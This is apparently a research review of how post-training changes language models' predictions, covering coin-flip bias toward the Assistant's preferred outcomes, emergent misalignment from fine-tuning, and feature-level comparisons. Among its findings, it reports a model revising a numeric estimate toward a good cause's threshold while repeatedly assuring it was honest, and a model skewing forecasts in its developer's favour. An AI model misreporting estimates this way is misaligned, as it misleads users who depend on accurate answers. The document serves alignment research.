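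The developers of OLMo 3.1 released copies of the model from each stage of its training, so Nguyen could see when the bias appeared. It was absent after the model learned to imitate example responses, and rose sharply at the next stage, which trained the model to favour the better of two responses. A related reasoning model went through the same kinds of stage without developing the bias, so post-training doesn't have to bias a model's predictions. Its second stage compared strong and weak reasoning rather than better and worse conduct by an assistant. But Nguyen didn't test the reasoning model's preferences, which may have been weaker.

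The most direct evidence on whether the agent and world model can be modified separately comes from models that other researchers had trained further on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice. Like training on insecure code, this tends to make an assistant behave badly in general. The requests in the training data were ordinary and only the Assistant's replies were bad, so the data provided no evidence that users wanted anything harmful. The training still changed the models' coin predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and financial versions came to favour the harmful outcome, with biases of −0.14 and −0.17, while the medical version had almost no bias. Sports and financial training reduced the bias in Qwen 2.5 14B from 0.62 to about 0.11, and reduced it less in Qwen 2.5 32B.

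A smaller bias could mean that the extra training partly undid the earlier post-training. That wouldn't explain why Llama's bias changed sign, although it was small to begin with. In Llama, at least, training that changed the Assistant's conduct also changed its predictions about somebody else, so that method could not change one without the other. Nguyen treats the misaligned Assistant as preferring harmful tasks, but reports direct preference tests only for the ordinary versions.

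### Why the coin favours the Assistant

Marks and colleagues consider three explanations. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the model's other output, perhaps including every character it simulates. The third explanation is that the network has learned to expect stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. It need not want those events, just as a reader can expect a detective to solve the case without wanting that outcome.

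The model is predicting what a user will type, so leakage could come from a change in what it expects of the user, even if its knowledge of coins is intact. A user who shared the Assistant's tastes might lie about the result or flip the coin again. Some evidence suggests that the Assistant is active during user messages. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified internal features that bring back the Assistant while a model is playing another character. Amplifying these features brought the Assistant back only if the amplification overlapped with a later user message.

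A simpler possibility is that post-training taught the model to avoid harmful text wherever it occurs. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in the text, it always changed the subject. In the coin experiment, the model might give "tails" a low probability because a request for harmful help would follow. All of the disliked tasks in both studies were harmful, so neither study can distinguish dislike from a general avoidance of harmful text. Nguyen's correlation doesn't distinguish them either, because a more harmful task might both appeal less to the Assistant and trigger stronger general avoidance.

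Nguyen looked for the bias inside the networks by converting the activations at each layer directly into predictions. The bias appeared mostly in later layers, which is consistent with both leakage from a character and a predictor that has preferences of its own.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A follow-up should use only harmless tasks, chosen so that the Assistant clearly prefers one to the other. Using harmless tasks would rule out a filter against harmful text as the explanation. The follow-up should then vary who reports the coin flip and whose task it decides. Nguyen usefully suggests adding coin flips that concern third parties and assistants trained to have different characters.

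If leakage affects only the people a model simulates, it should disappear when an automatic log reports the result. If the model expects events to suit the Assistant, the bias should survive in the log but disappear when the Assistant isn't involved. The table sets out what each explanation predicts:

| Text | The network has preferences | Traits leak into simulated people | Events suit the Assistant |
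|---|---|---|---|
| A user reports a coin that decides the Assistant's task | Favours the liked task | Favours the liked task | Favours the liked task |
| An automatic log reports the same coin | Favours the liked task | About 50% | Favours the liked task |
| A person reports a coin that decides a stranger's task, with no Assistant present | Favours the liked task, if the network cares what strangers do | Favours the liked task | About 50% |
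| An automatic log reports a coin for an Assistant that the text describes as having the opposite tastes | Favours the task the network originally liked | About 50% | Favours the task this Assistant likes |

The last row requires a check that the new description worked. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) points out that a model may keep its other choices the same because it has ignored the description. The experimenter should therefore ask the redescribed Assistant directly to choose between the tasks, and use only the descriptions that change its choice.

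Broader versions of leakage are harder to test. If the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, including logs, the predictions in the table's second column are almost the same as those in the first. A reader of the post by Marks and colleagues similarly complained that its persona account could have explained many of the results cited in its support even if they had come out the other way. A co-author disagreed, but making predictions in advance, as in the table, would avoid the problem.

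The experimenter could also use a biased coin. With a fair coin, the text favours neither result, so a preference may only be breaking a tie. Let $q$ be the stated chance of the liked outcome and $\hat q$ the chance the model gives it. If preferences add a fixed amount $b$ to the log odds, then

$$\log\frac{\hat q}{1-\hat q} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + b.$$

In the prompt about dice and poison, the model favoured the liked outcome by 88 to 1, so $b = \log 88$. Suppose the text instead gave the liked outcome a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. With the same $b$, the model's odds would be 88 to 9, a probability of about 91%. If the preference only broke ties, the model would assign the liked outcome a probability of 10%.

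A fixed $b$ would show that preferences can override the stated facts, but it would also make an accurate world model easier to recover. We could subtract $b$ from the log odds, much as we could change the floor in Network B by moving along one direction in its log probabilities. If the bias varied unpredictably with the wording and the stated odds, no such simple correction would work.

Finally, an experimenter could change the preference inside the network and check whether the predicted coin flip changes. This would edit the goal itself, but it requires finding a representation of liking. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* warns that a probe that predicts preferences may only recognise the type of task. If a model likes mathematics, for example, a probe for mathematical problems will seem to detect liking. The edit should therefore change the Assistant's choice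 between two tasks of the same type without changing its description of either one.

### Biased answers from later models

Preferences also affect the answers of newer models, though in the Assistant's own turn. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side would fund the good cause.

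In one example, a good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, along with repeated assurances that it was being honest. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own developer.

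Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. These preferences tended to be against activities that were morally controversial or could harm the user, so a general tendency to avoid harm may partly explain this result too.

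None of this shows that the models' underlying predictions had changed. An agent with an accurate, separate world model could still report a convenient number, or keep recalculating until it reached one. The series of giraffe estimates looks more like repeated recalculation. This explanation fits the coin experiment less well because the Assistant isn't the one speaking.

Post-training also changes how models predict people whose choices have nothing to do with the Assistant. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The chat format wasn't responsible for the difference, because base models still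 won about five times as often as they lost when both versions received identical plain text.

The post-trained models did better on one-off games, on choices between lotteries and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. This helps when people behave roughly that way, but not once they start to bluff and retaliate. The shift resembles persona leakage, with the simulated players becoming more like the Assistant. However, training can alter two separate parts of a network at once, so a change in both conduct and predictions doesn't prove that one mechanism caused both.

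### What post-training leaves alone

Outside chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. Claude, for example, treated a request for a cat poem as part of a computer file. This can also happen inside a chat. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in code, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python program. Marks and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the predictive model is still present and sometimes produces the output in place of the Assistant.

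The resemblance to base models is only partial. *BehaviorBox* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was more than 4 points higher for the chat version of a small Llama 2 model than for the original, and almost 3 points higher for the post-trained version of a small OLMo model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that post-training made models keep to their answers more firmly under pressure. Three post-trained models were about as firm in plain text as in chat format, so removing the chat format doesn't remove everything that post-training added. Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, however, were firmer in chat.

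Researchers have also compared the internal features of base and post-trained models. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version too. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

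*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Gemma 2 2B. The features specific to the chat version responded to things like harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own emotions. About 40% of these features were active mainly on the markers that separate the speakers' turns.

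A small share of features can have a large effect. Minder and colleagues ran activations from the middle of the base model through the later layers of the chat model, then added the 1,588 features most specific to chat. Near the start of a response, this halved the difference between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. The next 1,588 features reduced it by only 6%. Over whole responses, restoring the information their features missed helped slightly more than restoring all the features did. Their method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs, and they studied only the middle layers of small models.

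The Assistant's character also seems to come partly from pre-training. According to Anthropic's summary of *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had three open models play 275 characters and recorded their activations. The direction that best distinguished the characters ran from ghosts and hermits at one end to consultants and analysts, who resemble the Assistant, at the other. The base versions of some of these models had a very similar axis, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Shifting a post-trained model's activations away from the Assistant end made it take on other identities more readily.

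Keeping activations within their normal range on this axis roughly halved harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them, without reducing scores on tests of ability. The method appears to change the agent without changing the world model, but it intervenes only when activations leave that range, so it may have done very little during the tests of ability.

### What reused features can tell us

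These findings count against the idea that post-training builds a new agent from scratch. They are much weaker evidence that the agent and the world model are separate, because a feature that survives post-training may serve both. Reusing features may even be a reason to expect the two to mix. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training a model only on third-person stories about human characters also changed the Assistant. If the model uses the same features to describe other people and to shape the Assistant's conduct, changing how it does one can easily affect how it does the other.

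The Assistant may also have a special role among the characters a model can play. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) studied how models playing other characters judge whether they wrote a piece of text. For distinctive characters such as a pirate, the best predictor of these judgements was a comparison of how surprising the text was to that character and to the Assistant. This was true even when neither had written the text.

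Evidence about mechanisms is more useful than a count of features. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The parts that retrieve answers had almost identical effects in both versions, but post-training strengthened the parts that carry a user's stated opinion. So post-training can change how much a model defers to a user without changing how it looks up facts. A similar comparison for the coin would test whether one part represents the odds and another carries the Assistant's preference.

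Post-training can also create new behaviour by connecting old features in new ways. The base version of OLMo 3.1 suggests how this might happen. Nguyen found a bias of 0.31 towards the harmless outcome late in the network, which the final layers reduced to 0.10. After the second stage of post-training, the bias peaked at about 0.60 and 0.40 of it reached the output. The first stage had mostly erased the original bias, so post-training didn't simply uncover it. But the example shows that a base model can contain a preference that barely affects its predictions, and that changing how later layers process such a preference could alter those predictions even if every feature stayed the same.

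Marks and colleagues warn that features a model learned from human writing may be easier for people to interpret than those it learned in post-training. Researchers would then find mostly reused features, even if post-training had also created many new ones. If post-training had built a new agent, its features could be among the hardest to recognise.
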